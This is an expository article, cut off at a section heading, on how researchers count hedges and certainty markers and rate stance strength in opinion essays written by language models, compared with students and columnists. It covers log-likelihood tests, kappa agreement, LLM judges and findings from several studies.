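# Hedging, certainty markers and balanced conclusions in opinion essays written by language models

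## What counts as hedging, certainty and balance in an opinion essay?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chat models are language models trained further to answer users' requests, and people now use them to draft opinion essays and policy memos. People often complain that the essays are too cautious because they qualify their claims, add a section for the other side and end without taking a side.

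That complaint covers several habits that a researcher has to measure separately. A *hedge*, such as "may", "perhaps" or "in my opinion", weakens commitment to a claim, while a *certainty marker*, such as "clearly" or "undoubtedly", strengthens it. *Self-mention* is the writer's reference to himself or herself, as in "I" or "my view". Caution can also take up whole paragraphs, where a researcher looks for *counterarguments* (arguments for the side the essay does not take), *concessions* (admissions that a counterargument has some force, with or without a reply) and the replies. An essay's *stance* is the side it takes on its question (for, against or neutral), and its *stance strength* is how firmly it takes that side. A *balanced conclusion* is an ending that credits both sides without choosing between them.

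We can infer little about one level from evidence about another. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, found far fewer hedges in ChatGPT's essays than in those of British students, contrary to what the complaint suggests. But the number of hedges cannot show whether the essays took a side.

### Hyland's model of stance

Jiang and Hyland took their categories from Hyland's *Stance and engagement* (2005). For that study, Hyland searched 240 research articles from eight disciplines, 1.4 million words in all, for some 320 expressions, and interviewed academics about their writing. He uses "stance" broadly, for all the ways writers convey judgements and present themselves, not just the side they take.

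Hyland's model has three components. Evidentiality is the writer's expressed commitment to the reliability of a claim. Writers show it with hedges and with boosters, Hyland's and other linguists' term for certainty markers. Affect covers attitudes such as surprise or regret, which writers signal with words like "unfortunately" or "remarkable". Presence is the extent to which writers put themselves into the text, chiefly through "I" and "my".

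In this model, writers use hedges to withhold full commitment to a claim and, out of modesty or respect for colleagues, to leave readers room to disagree. So writers may hedge without being in doubt. They may also use certainty markers when they are unsure. One sociologist told Hyland that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". A count of markers measures how writers present their claims, which may be very different from how confident they are.

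A writer can use many hedges and many certainty markers, or few of both. In Hyland's counts, philosophers used 18.5 hedges and 9.7 certainty markers per 1,000 words, roughly twice as many of each as mechanical engineers, who used 8.2 and 5.0. Fewer hedges therefore don't necessarily mean more certainty. A text with few hedges may be assertive, or it may be flat, with little sign of the writer.

### Why counting is hard

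The word "may" is a hedge when it expresses doubt ("The policy may fail") but not when it gives permission ("Visitors may park here"), so searching an essay for the word isn't enough to count hedges. Jiang and Hyland read every search hit in context. They excluded permissive "may" and counted "we" as self-mention only where it excludes the reader. Both of them independently coded a tenth of the material and agreed on 96% of it.

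Some words are hard to classify even in context. In "If the fare rose, fewer people would ride", the word "would" marks a hypothetical, and the writer may be entirely sure of the result. In "I would say the fare is too high", it softens a claim. "Would" accounted for 599 of the 1,659 hedges that Jiang and Hyland counted in the student essays. If half of those 599 were plain hypotheticals, the students' total would fall by 18%.

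"Must" is similarly ambiguous as a marker of certainty. It expresses a confident inference in "There must be a cause" but a duty in "The government must act." Negation is a worse problem because it can reverse a marker's meaning. "The evidence does not clearly support the ban" expresses doubt, but a search for "clearly" would count it as confidence.

The lists also involve judgement. Jiang and Hyland class "think" and "believe" as certainty markers but "feel" and "in my opinion" as hedges. "I think the ban is wrong" therefore counts as certainty and "In my opinion the ban is wrong" as hedging, though many readers would hear no difference. A sociologist in Hyland's interviews called "think" a tough-minded verb, which gives the choice some support, but another researcher could reasonably make the opposite one. "Argue" is also listed as a hedge, so an essay that keeps reporting what supporters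 and opponents argue can collect hedges without the writer softening any of their own claims.

A computer count needs a stricter list. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) studied short explanations that models gave for their verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas. They kept only markers that worked reliably in this material, such as "clearly" and "obviously" for confidence and "seems" and "perhaps" for uncertainty. They scored each explanation as the number of confidence markers minus the number of uncertainty markers, per 100 words. This method is quick and repeatable, but it gives a text with five markers of each kind the same score, zero, as a text with none.

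### Rates, differences and significance

Longer texts tend to contain more of any given word, so researchers turn raw counts into rates. The rate per 1,000 words is the raw count divided by the total number of words, times 1,000. In an example from McEnery and Hardie (2012), a word occurs 52 times in a collection of 50,000 words and 57 times in another of 75,000, which gives rates of 1.04 and 0.76 per 1,000 words.

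The percentage difference is the gap between the two rates divided by the rate in the reference collection. The word is 37% more frequent in the smaller collection if the larger one is the reference, and 27% less frequent in the larger collection if the smaller one is. Both figures describe the same gap, so a percentage difference means little unless the reader knows which collection is the reference.

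Could a gap of this size be an accident? The log-likelihood test compares the actual counts with the counts one would expect if the word were equally common in both collections. The two collections together have 109 hits in 125,000 words. The smaller one has 40% of the words, so it should have 40% of the hits, or 43.6, and the larger should have 65.4. The formula is

G² = 2 × [a × ln(a/E₁) + b × ln(b/E₂)]

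where a and b are the actual counts, E₁ and E₂ the expected ones, and ln the natural logarithm. For the example G² comes to about 2.65. According to UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, an online tool from Lancaster University, a value of 3.8 or more is significant at the 5% level and 6.6 or more at the 1% level. The 37% gap does not pass. McEnery and Hardie warn that the test needs raw counts and never rates, since the formula already allows for the sizes of the collections.

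Suppose both collections were ten times as large, with ten times as many hits. The rates and the percentage difference would stay the same, but G² would rise to about 26.5, far past the threshold. Gabrielatos and Marchi, in *Keyness*, separate effect size from statistical significance for this reason. The percentage difference measures the size of the gap, while the log-likelihood value also depends on the amount of text.

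A deeper problem is that the test treats every word as an independent draw, even though a writer who has used an expression once is likely to use it again in the same text. Bestgen (2017), in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests*, repeats an example from Oakes and Farrow. A related test, chi-square, picked out "thalidomide" as one of the most typical words of British English, although all 55 occurrences came from a single text.

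Bestgen then checked how often such findings hold up. He compared a million words of British English with a million words of American English, and looked up each apparent difference in two much larger collections. The log-likelihood test flagged 805 words at a very strict threshold, and the larger collections confirmed 81% of them. A test that compares frequencies text by text flagged only 122, and the larger collections confirmed all but one. In essays, one student who often writes "in my opinion" can raise the figure for a whole class. A very large gap between two groups of essays probably reflects a real difference, but a G² of 5 or 6 is weak evidence of one.

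### Labelling paragraphs and whole essays

A word list cannot identify a counterargument, let alone a balanced conclusion. Hyland notes that writers do not always mark their position in words, and that readers may find it significant when an author declines to draw an obvious conclusion. A reader therefore has to go through the essay and label these features, and that reader is now often an LLM judge, a language model that labels texts in place of human coders.

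*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written essays with human contributions to debates in the New York Times and the Boston Review. A judge gave each paragraph one or more roles. A paragraph counts as a counterclaim (the paper's word for a counterargument) if it mainly states the opposing position, and as a rebuttal if it mainly answers that position. A concession acknowledges that an opposing concern has real force, without returning to the writer's own case. Under a wider definition that also includes "To be sure, but", the same essays will contain more concessions.

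To rate stance, the judge first wrote down the two sides of each yes-or-no question as short statements. It then read the essay and chose among strong support, weak support, neutral, weak opposition and strong opposition. Under the instructions, "strong" means that the final position is decisive and minimally qualified, while "weak" means that the essay leans to one side but with meaningful qualifications, a limited scope or noticeable hedging. Tone alone should not determine the rating, so a calmly written essay can still be rated "strong".

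In this scheme, "neutral" covers essays that reject the question's premise or replace the question with a different one, as well as essays with balanced conclusions. An essay that argues fiercely that the whole debate is a distraction would count as neutral. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used coarser labels in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, where an LLM judge sorted essays on whether money leads to happiness into for, against and neutral. With no "weak" label, an essay that answers "yes, up to a point" has to go under either "for" or "neutral", so the shares of neutral essays from the two schemes are not directly comparable.

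How far can one trust the labels? The usual check is to have two coders label the same texts and see how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, though, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction can be large. Two of the researchers behind *Argument Collapse* labelled 83 paragraphs by hand. They agreed on the manner of writing (argument, explanation, narrative or description) for 84.1% of the paragraphs and on the paragraph's role for only 54.2%, but kappa was 0.49 in both cases. Most paragraphs in opinion essays are argument, so coders would often agree on the manner by chance. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement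 was about 69% for manner and about 10% for role, which had nine labels and allowed more than one per paragraph.

One of the researchers labelled the stance of 20 essays and matched the judge on 14, a kappa of 0.625. That is decent agreement, but the sample is so small that one more or one fewer match would change kappa by about 0.06. The judge did worse on paragraph roles, with a kappa of 0.44 against the human coders' agreed labels, so counts of concessions and rebuttals are less reliable than counts of sides.

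Coders generally agree more when the question is coarser. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, human coders sorted models' free-form moral advice into five verdicts, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.57. It rose to 0.76 when the only question was whether the narrator was to blame. Coders will probably also agree more readily on which side an essay takes than on how strongly it takes it.

### Two invented passages

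The following passages are inventions, each 85 words long, on whether a city should make its buses free. Call this one "Abolish the fare":

> The city should make its buses free. Free travel would probably fill empty seats, and it may help some families who run short of money at the end of the month. Drivers' unions say that crowding could get worse, and perhaps they are right about the morning peak. But that seems to be a reason to buy more buses, and the money could possibly come from parking charges. In my opinion the council has waited long enough. It should abolish the fare this year.

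And this one "No simple answer":

> Free buses divide this city. A fare takes money from the people who have the least, and the council's own survey clearly proves the point. Every free ride also costs the city money, and lost fares often mean fewer buses at night. Both facts are undeniable. Supporters of free travel care about poor families, and opponents care about a service that runs. The council must weigh one good against the other, and residents must decide which matters more to them. There is no simple answer.

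| | Abolish the fare | No simple answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 9 ("would", "probably", "may", "could" twice, "perhaps", "seems", "possibly", "in my opinion") | 1 ("often") |
| Certainty markers | 0 | 3 ("clearly", "proves", "undeniable"), or 5 with both uses of "must" |
| Self-mention | 1 ("my") | 0 |
| Counterargument | Yes: crowding | An argument for each side |
| Concession | Yes: the unions may be right about the morning peak | Credits both sides |
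| Reply | Yes: buy more buses | None |
| Stance | For | Neutral |
| Stance strength | Strong | None to measure |

"Abolish the fare" looks more timid than "No simple answer" if we only count words. It has 106 hedges per 1,000 words, against 12 in "No simple answer", and its net score of confidence minus uncertainty would be about −11 per 100 words, against +2. But the opening sentence of "Abolish the fare" tells the reader what the writer would do about the buses, while "No simple answer" never does.

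The reason is what the markers apply to. "Abolish the fare" hedges its predictions and its claims about costs, but its recommendation is unconditional. "No simple answer" uses certainty markers for facts that each side could accept, and it makes no recommendation.

Coding even these short passages requires judgment. "Would" is a hypothetical, and "could get worse" is the unions' hedge rather than the writer's, so a strict coder might count seven hedges instead of nine. Both uses of "must" state duties rather than certainty. Strictly speaking, "No simple answer" cannot contain a counterargument, because it takes no side to argue against. The instructions in *Argument Collapse* mention noticeable hedging as a sign of weak support, so some judges would probably mark "Abolish the fare" down to "weak". This could distort any comparison of stance strength, because the label should depend on the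 essay's final position rather than on how many hedges it contains.

### How a chat model is made

To build a chat model, a developer first trains a program to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the right word more likely. The resulting model can continue an angry column as readily as an encyclopedia entry, because the text contains both. Post-training turns this predictor into something that answers requests. The developer trains it on example answers, and raters compare alternative answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses these ratings to train a separate program, the reward model, to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The chat model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers may also write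 rules for the model's behavior and use them to choose examples or guide the scoring.

Jiang and Hyland attribute the shortage of stance markers in ChatGPT's essays to the prediction stage. They argue that a program that continues text according to statistical patterns isn't trying to express a personal position. That may partly explain the missing markers, but it is a much weaker explanation for essays that don't take a side. Many opinion writers do take sides, so a model that predicts their writing well should too. Post-training seems a more likely cause.

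### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation for balanced essays is trained neutrality. A company with customers of every political persuasion has a reason to keep its product out of political fights, and it can write rules or choose training examples to do this. If this is the cause, neutral essays should be common on contested political questions and rare on others. How often they appear should also differ by developer, because each company makes its own rules. Kim and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the sensitivity of debate questions as low, medium or high. Cleaning up the trash in New York's subways was an example of low sensitivity, and a religious exemption from contraception coverage was an example of high sensitivity. On this explanation, the share of neutral essays should rise steeply with the sensitivity rating.

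Balance may instead be a habit of style that nobody chose as a policy. If raters tend to prefer measured answers to ordinary questions, the reward model will score those answers highly, and the chat model will produce them everywhere, even where they make no sense. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that post-training may favour safe and broadly acceptable responses. This habit should also appear on harmless topics, such as whether restaurants should keep salt shakers on the table, one of the debates in their collection. It should persist even when the user tells the model to take a side, so a model asked to argue for salt shakers would still include a paragraph on blood pressure and end by recommending moderation. A developer has less reason to apply a neutrality rule once the user has assigned a side, but could write one that covers this case.

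The remaining possibility is a hidden preference. An essay can decline to choose and still give one side more words, better evidence or the last say. One lopsided essay doesn't prove a preference, because almost any essay will lean a little by accident. A hidden preference would make repeated essays on the same issue lean the same way. If the direction of each lean were a coin toss, all ten essays in a set of ten would lean the same way in only about one set in 500. The wording of the question could also produce a consistent lean, so a fair test has to ask it both as a proposal to ban something and as a proposal to allow it.

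These explanations can be true at the same time. A developer's neutrality rule could stop a model from openly taking a side while a preference still shows in what the essay emphasizes, and a stylistic habit could produce the same balanced ending on topics that no rule covers. Researchers can distinguish the explanations by comparing essays across topics, developers, instructions and repeated runs.

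## Do models use more hedges and certainty markers than students?

Jiang and Hyland found fewer hedges and fewer certainty markers in essays by GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, than in essays by British students. The lower number of certainty markers fits the complaint that chat models write too cautiously, but the lower number of hedges does not. Jiang and Hyland compared 145 student essays with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics through ChatGPT. The student essays come from LOCNESS, the Louvain Corpus of Native English Essays, and cover eight topics, including boxing, fox hunting, the lottery and Britain's relationship to the European Union. Essays in both sets average a little over 500 words.

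| | GPT-4, count | Students, count | GPT-4, per 1,000 words | Students, per 1,000 words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 543 | 1,659 | 7.46 | 21.25 | 65% |
| Certainty markers | 222 | 771 | 3.05 | 9.88 | 69% |
| Attitude markers ("unfortunately", "essential") | 122 | 251 | 1.68 | 3.22 | 48% |
| Self-mention | 6 | 250 | 0.08 | 3.20 | 97% |

GPT-4's essays have 543 hedges in 72,819 words, or 7.46 per 1,000 words. The students' essays have 1,659 in 78,060 words, or 21.25 per 1,000. GPT-4's rate is lower by 13.79, or 65%. The difference has a log-likelihood value of 518, well above the threshold for significance, and is too large to come from a few students who often write "perhaps".

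The average student used eleven hedges and five certainty markers per essay. GPT-4 used fewer than four hedges and one or two certainty markers. The word "I" appears 243 times in the student essays and once in GPT-4's. The count of students' self-mentions is probably too low, because Jiang and Hyland's list for the students contains only "I" and "me", although one student they quote writes "My reasons for this are as follows".

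The students set a high baseline for hedging. They hedged at a higher rate than the philosophers in Hyland's study of research articles, while GPT-4 hedged at a lower rate than his mechanical engineers. Jiang and Hyland offer two possible explanations for the students' high figures. Short essays leave little room for evidence, so writers have to make their case by taking a visible position. Alternatively, the students may have been inexperienced and, in the researchers' words, "over-egging the pudding", in which case part of the gap between them and GPT-4 comes from students hedging too much.

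### "Would" and the other hedges

The word "would" accounts for more than half of the gap in hedges. Jiang and Hyland counted it 599 times in the student essays and 18 times in GPT-4's, but many of the students' uses are probably hypotheticals rather than hedges. One student they quote writes that "if boxing were to be banned" many people would lose their jobs, without sounding doubtful about it.

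Taking "would" out of both totals leaves 525 hedges for GPT-4 (7.2 per 1,000 words) and 1,060 for the students (13.6 per 1,000), and the gap shrinks from 65% to 47%. These figures are calculated from Jiang and Hyland's counts and don't appear in their paper. The log-likelihood value falls to about 149, still far above the threshold. Removing every "would" also undercounts the students' hedges, since some students did use it to soften a claim. A fair figure for the gap therefore lies between 47% and 65%.

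Oddly, at most 18 of GPT-4's 145 essays contain "would" in a use that Jiang and Hyland counted. Students asked about banning fox hunting tend to imagine the ban and work out what would follow. GPT-4 wrote on the same topics but seems to have argued this way much less.

Sorting the remaining hedges by type shows a difference that isn't visible in the totals. The rates below are again calculated from the published word lists, and the grouping is rough.

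| Hedges per 1,000 words | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| "would" | 0.25 | 7.67 |
| "could", "may", "might" | 3.16 | 5.69 |
| "often", "sometimes", "frequently", "typically", "usually", "generally" | 2.27 | 1.10 |
| "feel", "in my opinion", "in my view", "perhaps", "maybe", "probably", "possibly" | 0.15 | 1.96 |
| All others | 1.63 | 4.83 |

GPT-4 used frequency words about twice as often as the students did. Its most common hedge was "often", which it used 125 times, compared with the students' 49. A writer who says that lotteries "often" attract poorer players limits the generalisation without expressing personal doubt. But the students were about thirteen times as likely to use words that mark a claim as the writer's own guess or opinion. They wrote "probably" 28 times and GPT-4 wrote it once. "In my opinion" appears 19 times in the student essays and never in GPT-4's.

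The certainty markers differ in a similar way. The students wrote "of course", "surely", "really" and "never". None of these appears in the list for GPT-4, which favoured words about evidence such as "establish", "demonstrate" and "evident". "Must" is by far the most common certainty marker in GPT-4's essays, with 83 of the 222 cases, and the students used it at nearly the same rate (84 times). Jiang and Hyland do not mention excluding "must" when it states a duty. Leaving out every "must" widens the gap in certainty markers from 69% to 78%.

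The paper counts "think" and "believe" as certainty markers. The students used the two words 142 times and GPT-4 used them six times. If they were counted as hedges instead, the students would still have many more certainty markers than GPT-4 (8.06 per 1,000 words against 2.97), and their lead in hedges would grow.

GPT-4's essays consist mostly of plain statements. A sentence like "Public transport reduces congestion" contains neither a hedge nor a certainty marker. Jiang and Hyland take the shortage of hedges as a sign of more unequivocal assertions, but such sentences may sound like a textbook.

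GPT-4 used few markers of either kind, but its ratio of hedges to certainty markers may help explain why people still find its essays cautious. It used 2.4 hedges for every certainty marker, close to the students' 2.2. Excluding the ambiguous words "would" and "must" raises GPT-4's ratio to 3.8 and lowers the students' to 1.5.

Güçlü (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Argue Through Structure or Stance?*, also found that hedges stand out in ChatGPT's writing. She analysed 75 of its argumentative essays on fifteen topics and reported a clear preference for markers that writers use to take a position or address readers, above all hedges. The preference was stronger in essays on sports, psychology and economics than in those on history or nutrition, so the choice of topics can affect the result. Her finding is compatible with Jiang and Hyland's, because hedges can make up most of a model's stance markers,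 as in the GPT-4 essays they studied (61%), and still be rarer than in human writing.

### Is the comparison fair?

In their prompt for the essays on transport, Jiang and Hyland told ChatGPT that it was "an expert in academic writing" and asked for 16 argumentative essays of about 500 words each, in "a persuasive writing style". Every part of that prompt could affect the counts of hedges and certainty markers.

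The instruction to persuade may well explain some of GPT-4's missing hedges, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. It should also have led to more certainty markers, and GPT-4 used them at less than a third of the students' rate. The academic role is a bigger problem for the self-mention figures, because many guides to academic writing discourage "I". A request for a personal opinion column might have produced a very different figure.

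It is unclear which role ChatGPT was given when it wrote the essays. *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026), an overview of Hyland and Jiang's work on ChatGPT, quotes the transport prompt with a different opening, in which ChatGPT is "a competent university-student writer". The difference could matter because an expert and a student might hedge differently.

Requesting 16 essays at once creates a statistical problem. When a model writes several essays in one conversation, it predicts the later ones partly from the earlier ones, so a turn of phrase can spread through the whole batch. At 16 essays per request, 145 essays make about nine batches, so the number of independent samples may be closer to nine than to 145. Hyland's overview describes each essay as generated independently, which would remove the problem, but that is hard to reconcile with the prompt it quotes. The gap in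 hedges is probably too large for batching to have created it. Smaller differences, such as the one in attitude markers, are less reliable.

The student essays appear to date from the 1990s or earlier, since UCLouvain, the Belgian university behind the corpus, asks researchers to cite it through a 1998 chapter. The topics fit that date, as Britain's National Lottery began in 1994 and the scare over British beef peaked in 1996. Their age means that no student could have had help from a chatbot, but also that the study compares a model from the 2020s with students who wrote a generation earlier.

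The age of the student essays could explain some of their uses of "would". Students writing about Europe in the 1990s were arguing about a possible closer union, so it was natural to use the conditional, whereas GPT-4 wrote after Britain had left the EU. Counting "would" separately for each topic would test this guess, because the debate over banning boxing has changed much less.

The students' level is also unclear. Jiang and Hyland call the essays A-level work in their abstract, which would make the writers school pupils of about 18, but say in their conclusion that British undergraduates wrote them. UCLouvain's description of the *LOCNESS* corpus lists 60,209 words of British A-level essays and 95,695 words of British university essays. The sample has 78,060 words, so at least 17,851 must come from university students, and all of them could. The safest description is "British students".

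These problems limit the result to one model, mostly one style of prompt, and one group of young writers from decades ago, but none of them reverses it.

### Other counts of ChatGPT's essays

The same two researchers have published several other comparisons, but all five of their studies use the same two sets of essays, 290 in total, as Hyland explains in his overview. The later studies add detail about those essays, but together the five count as only one observation on whether models hedge less than students. In *Rhetorical distinctions*, Jiang and Hyland (2025) studied metadiscourse, the language writers use to organise a text and deal with their readers. They again found significantly fewer hedges, certainty markers and attitude markers in ChatGPT's essays, which they called clear and logically organised but impersonal. In *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (2025), they found that ChatGPT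 also used fewer questions to the reader and fewer personal asides.

In an independent comparison, *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) took 90 essays that high-school students, all non-native speakers of English, had posted on a feedback forum. They gave each topic to the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4, and asked only for an essay of about 200 words.

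They counted phrases such as "I think", "it is believed" and "in my opinion", which they call epistemic markers. The averages were 0.06 for the students, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and 0.00 for GPT-4. These are probably rates per sentence, because whole-number counts per essay that averaged 0.06 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.24, and the one reported for the students is 0.06. At 19 sentences an essay, the average student used about one such phrase per essay. GPT-3.5 used about one in every four essays, and GPT-4 used almost none. This agrees with Jiang and Hyland's finding that opinion phrases are what GPT-4's essays lack most.

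Herbold and colleagues' figures for modals are harder to interpret. Students averaged 10.84, GPT-3.5 8.97 and GPT-4 6.12, but the category mixes hedges with certainty markers, because it covers modal verbs together with words such as "potentially" and "definitely". Herbold and colleagues also report these results without a unit. The figures are much too high for rates per sentence and look like counts per essay, which would be affected by essay length. The students' essays averaged 339 words, GPT-3.5's 248 and GPT-4's 254.

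If the figures are counts per essay, GPT-3.5 used more modals per 1,000 words than the students (about 36 compared with about 32), and GPT-4 used fewer (about 24). GPT-4 used fewer modals than GPT-3.5 on either reading of the figures, because the two models' essays are almost equally long.

In the same study, 111 teachers rated essays without being told who or what had written them. Despite the absence of these words, GPT-4's essays averaged 4.68 on a scale from zero to six, compared with 3.69 for the students'.

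In *Hedges and Boosters in AI and Human Writing*, Shalevska found the opposite for hedges. She compared 100 essays by GPT-3.5 with 100 human-written sample essays and searched for five hedges: "possibly", "might", "may", "could" and "seem". GPT-3.5 used them 5.4 times per 1,000 words and the human writers 3.9 times. The difference comes entirely from "may", which appears 134 times in the GPT-3.5 essays and 57 times in the human ones, although the human essays contain about a third more words. Without "may", the rates are 0.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.4 for the human writers.

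Shalevska's five-word list doesn't explain the disagreement with Jiang and Hyland, at least for hedges. The comparison can be repeated with four of the five words using Jiang and Hyland's published word lists, which don't include "seem".

| "possibly", "might", "may" and "could" per 1,000 words | Model | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Shalevska (GPT-3.5; sample essays) | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Jiang and Hyland (GPT-4; British students) | 3.2 | 5.9 |

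The two studies still disagree when the same words are compared. GPT-4 used these hedges less than GPT-3.5 did, and the British students used them more than the writers of the sample essays did. Both differences lower the model's use of hedges relative to the human writers'. Modals also became less frequent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in Herbold and colleagues' study, so the change of model probably explains part of the disagreement. The choice of human writers matters about as much, so a claim that a model hedges more or less than "people" should specify which people.

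The length of the word list does matter for certainty markers. Shalevska reports that GPT-3.5 used none, but she searched only for "clearly", "definitely", "certainly", "obviously" and the verb "claim". These five words occur 32 times in the human essays. Jiang and Hyland's list for GPT-4 doesn't include the four adverbs either, but they found 222 other certainty markers in its essays, including "must", "always" and "undoubtedly". The four adverbs do seem to be missing from both models' writing, but this doesn't show that all expressions of certainty are missing. "Claim" is also a strange choice for the list, since a writer who reports what "some people claim" is usually keeping a distance from it, and Jiang and Hyland count the word as a hedge.

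### Hesitancy that word lists miss

All these counts miss a kind of caution familiar from chatbot prose, in which a sentence avoids taking a position without using a hedge word. One of the two invented passages about bus fares ends with "There is no simple answer", which is the most evasive sentence in the passage but contains no hedge on anyone's list.

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) counted sentences of this sort and separated what he calls genuine epistemic markers from performed hesitancy. Genuine markers tie a claim to evidence or give it a degree of likelihood. They include modal verbs such as "may" and "must", adverbs from "possibly" to "certainly", phrases such as "judging by the biopsy results", and references to a source or an observation. Both hedges and certainty markers fall into this group.

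Performed hesitancy sounds uncertain without saying what is uncertain or why. Bakhshi distinguishes two forms. Complexity tokens are stock phrases, such as "deeply nuanced", that a writer uses to call a matter difficult without explaining why. Meta-epistemic gestures are remarks such as "It depends on how one defines causation", made without giving the definitions.

He compared 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by experts, non-experts and language models. The expert texts came from magazines and institutes such as Aeon, the New Yorker and the Cato Institute, and the non-expert texts from Medium and Real Life Magazine. All the human texts date from before November 2022, to rule out help from chatbots. Four newer models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions drawn from the expert texts. He prompted them to write 1,500 words, take a clear position, acknowledge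 a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty.

| Markers per sentence | Models | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed hesitancy | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Genuine markers | 0.242 | 0.283 | 0.182 |

Performed hesitancy appeared about once every nine sentences in the models' texts, twice the human rate of about once every seventeen or eighteen. Experts and non-experts had similar rates, which suggests that performed hesitancy isn't just a sign of not knowing much. Both forms of it were more common in the models' texts. A rough subtraction, using the average number of complexity tokens per text, suggests that "it depends" remarks account for about two thirds of the models' surplus over the experts.

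Bakhshi's results and Jiang and Hyland's can both be right, because a model can use few words like "probably" and still write repeatedly that the question is complicated. Phrases like "deeply nuanced" and "no easy answers" are not on Jiang and Hyland's list, so they would have missed nearly everything that Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy. His figures for genuine markers are the closest to theirs, and there the models fall between the experts and the non-experts. That is a milder result than Jiang and Hyland's, where GPT-4 used far fewer than the students, but the writers, models and prompts all differ.

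Jiang and Hyland found that ChatGPT asked its readers fewer questions than the students did. Bakhshi also measured questions and found a similar difference, with 2.3 rhetorical questions per text from the models, compared with 5.6 from the experts and 5.1 from the non-experts.

The doubling Bakhshi found is less reliable than it looks, because a language model did the coding and he did not systematically check its labels against human coders. People would also be likely to disagree about which hesitancy is genuine and which is performed. For example, "It depends on how one defines causation" is empty unless the next sentence supplies the definitions, and a judge that labels sentences one at a time can easily miss them.

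The prompt is the other reason. Bakhshi argues that the instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty probably reduced performed hesitancy, and that models would show even more of it without the instruction. But the instruction could equally have increased it, because a model that has to mention uncertainty in every essay, even when it has no particular doubt to report, can resort to remarks about complexity. The human writers had no such instruction. Running the same questions with and without it would show which effect it has.

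Although the prompt told the models to take a clear position, Bakhshi's judge marked 18 of the 75 model texts (24%) as ending in unresolved uncertainty, compared with two of the expert texts and six of the non-expert ones. He suggests that models may have learned to produce phrases like "remains an open question" whether or not the evidence is inconclusive. If so, hesitancy in a model's conclusion, like hesitancy in its sentences, could be a matter of phrasing.

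He found no significant differences between the four models and concluded that the pattern holds for language models in general. But with 13 texts from Claude and 12 from Gemini, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

The comparisons with students all use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Bakhshi's models are much more recent, but he compared them with journalists, essayists and bloggers. To learn whether a current model hedges less than a student, someone would have to repeat Jiang and Hyland's count with new essays from both, requesting the essays one at a time and adding the stock phrases about complexity to the list.

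## How do models compare with columnists and public debaters?

Columnists and public debaters set a higher standard of commitment than students, because newspaper editors and television producers look for people who already hold an opinion, while students write opinion essays because a teacher told them to. Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison between models and such writers, labelling the position of whole essays instead of counting words. Most of the models' essays took a side, but less firmly than the human writers' essays did.

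The human essays come from two publications. Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that closed in 2018, invited several writers to answer the same question in short essays. Kim and colleagues used 1,039 of these from 195 debates, with a median length of 352 words. They added 448 replies, with a median length of 1,150 words, from 61 forums in the Boston Review, a magazine that commissions responses to a lead essay. They left out debates whose answers would change within about a year, since a model trained later might answer differently for that reason alone.

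Five models from 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions under three prompts. With the default prompt, a model received the question and a short brief, and wrote one essay at a time. With the diversity prompt, it had to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible. With the guided prompt, it received one human writer's central claim, background and tone, and had to write as that person.

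### Side and strength

In 97 of the New York Times debates, the question has two clear sides. For these debates, an LLM judge placed each essay on the five-step scale from strong support to strong opposition.

| | Human writers | Models, default prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Strong stance, for or against | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Weak stance, for or against | 16.7% | 27.2% |
| Neutral | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| For the proposition, strong or weak | 49.7% | 56.1% |
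| Against the proposition, strong or weak | 43.1% | 34.5% |

The weak shares are 100% minus the strong and neutral shares. Strong stances are 12.7 percentage points less common in the models' essays than in the human ones. The models' essays are more often weak, by 10.5 points, and more often neutral, by 2.2, so more than four fifths of the gap comes from essays that take a side but qualify it. Among essays that take a side, 82% of the human ones and 70% of the models' do so strongly.

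The gap in neutral essays may be due to chance. The stance labels cover 8,496 essays, or sixteen per human writer, made up of the writer's own essay and one from each of five models under each of three prompts. That implies 531 human essays, only about 38 of them neutral, and 2,655 model essays under the default prompt. Even if all the essays were independent, the 2.2-point gap would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 1.3 points, and a gap must be about twice its standard error to pass the 5% threshold. The gap in strong stances is about six times its standard error. Essays by one model on one question resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger for both gaps, but the gap in strong stances is far enough above the threshold to allow for this.

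So these models rarely avoided taking a side. But the judge was told to rate any essay that leans at all as "weak" rather than "neutral". Some of the 27% may be essays that weigh both sides until the last paragraph and lean only slightly there, which many readers would call balanced.

The models also supported the proposition more often than the human writers did. But the editors may have recruited writers for both sides, which would be enough to explain the almost even split among the human essays.

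 The lean is therefore weak evidence of bias.

### When the prompt asks for disagreement

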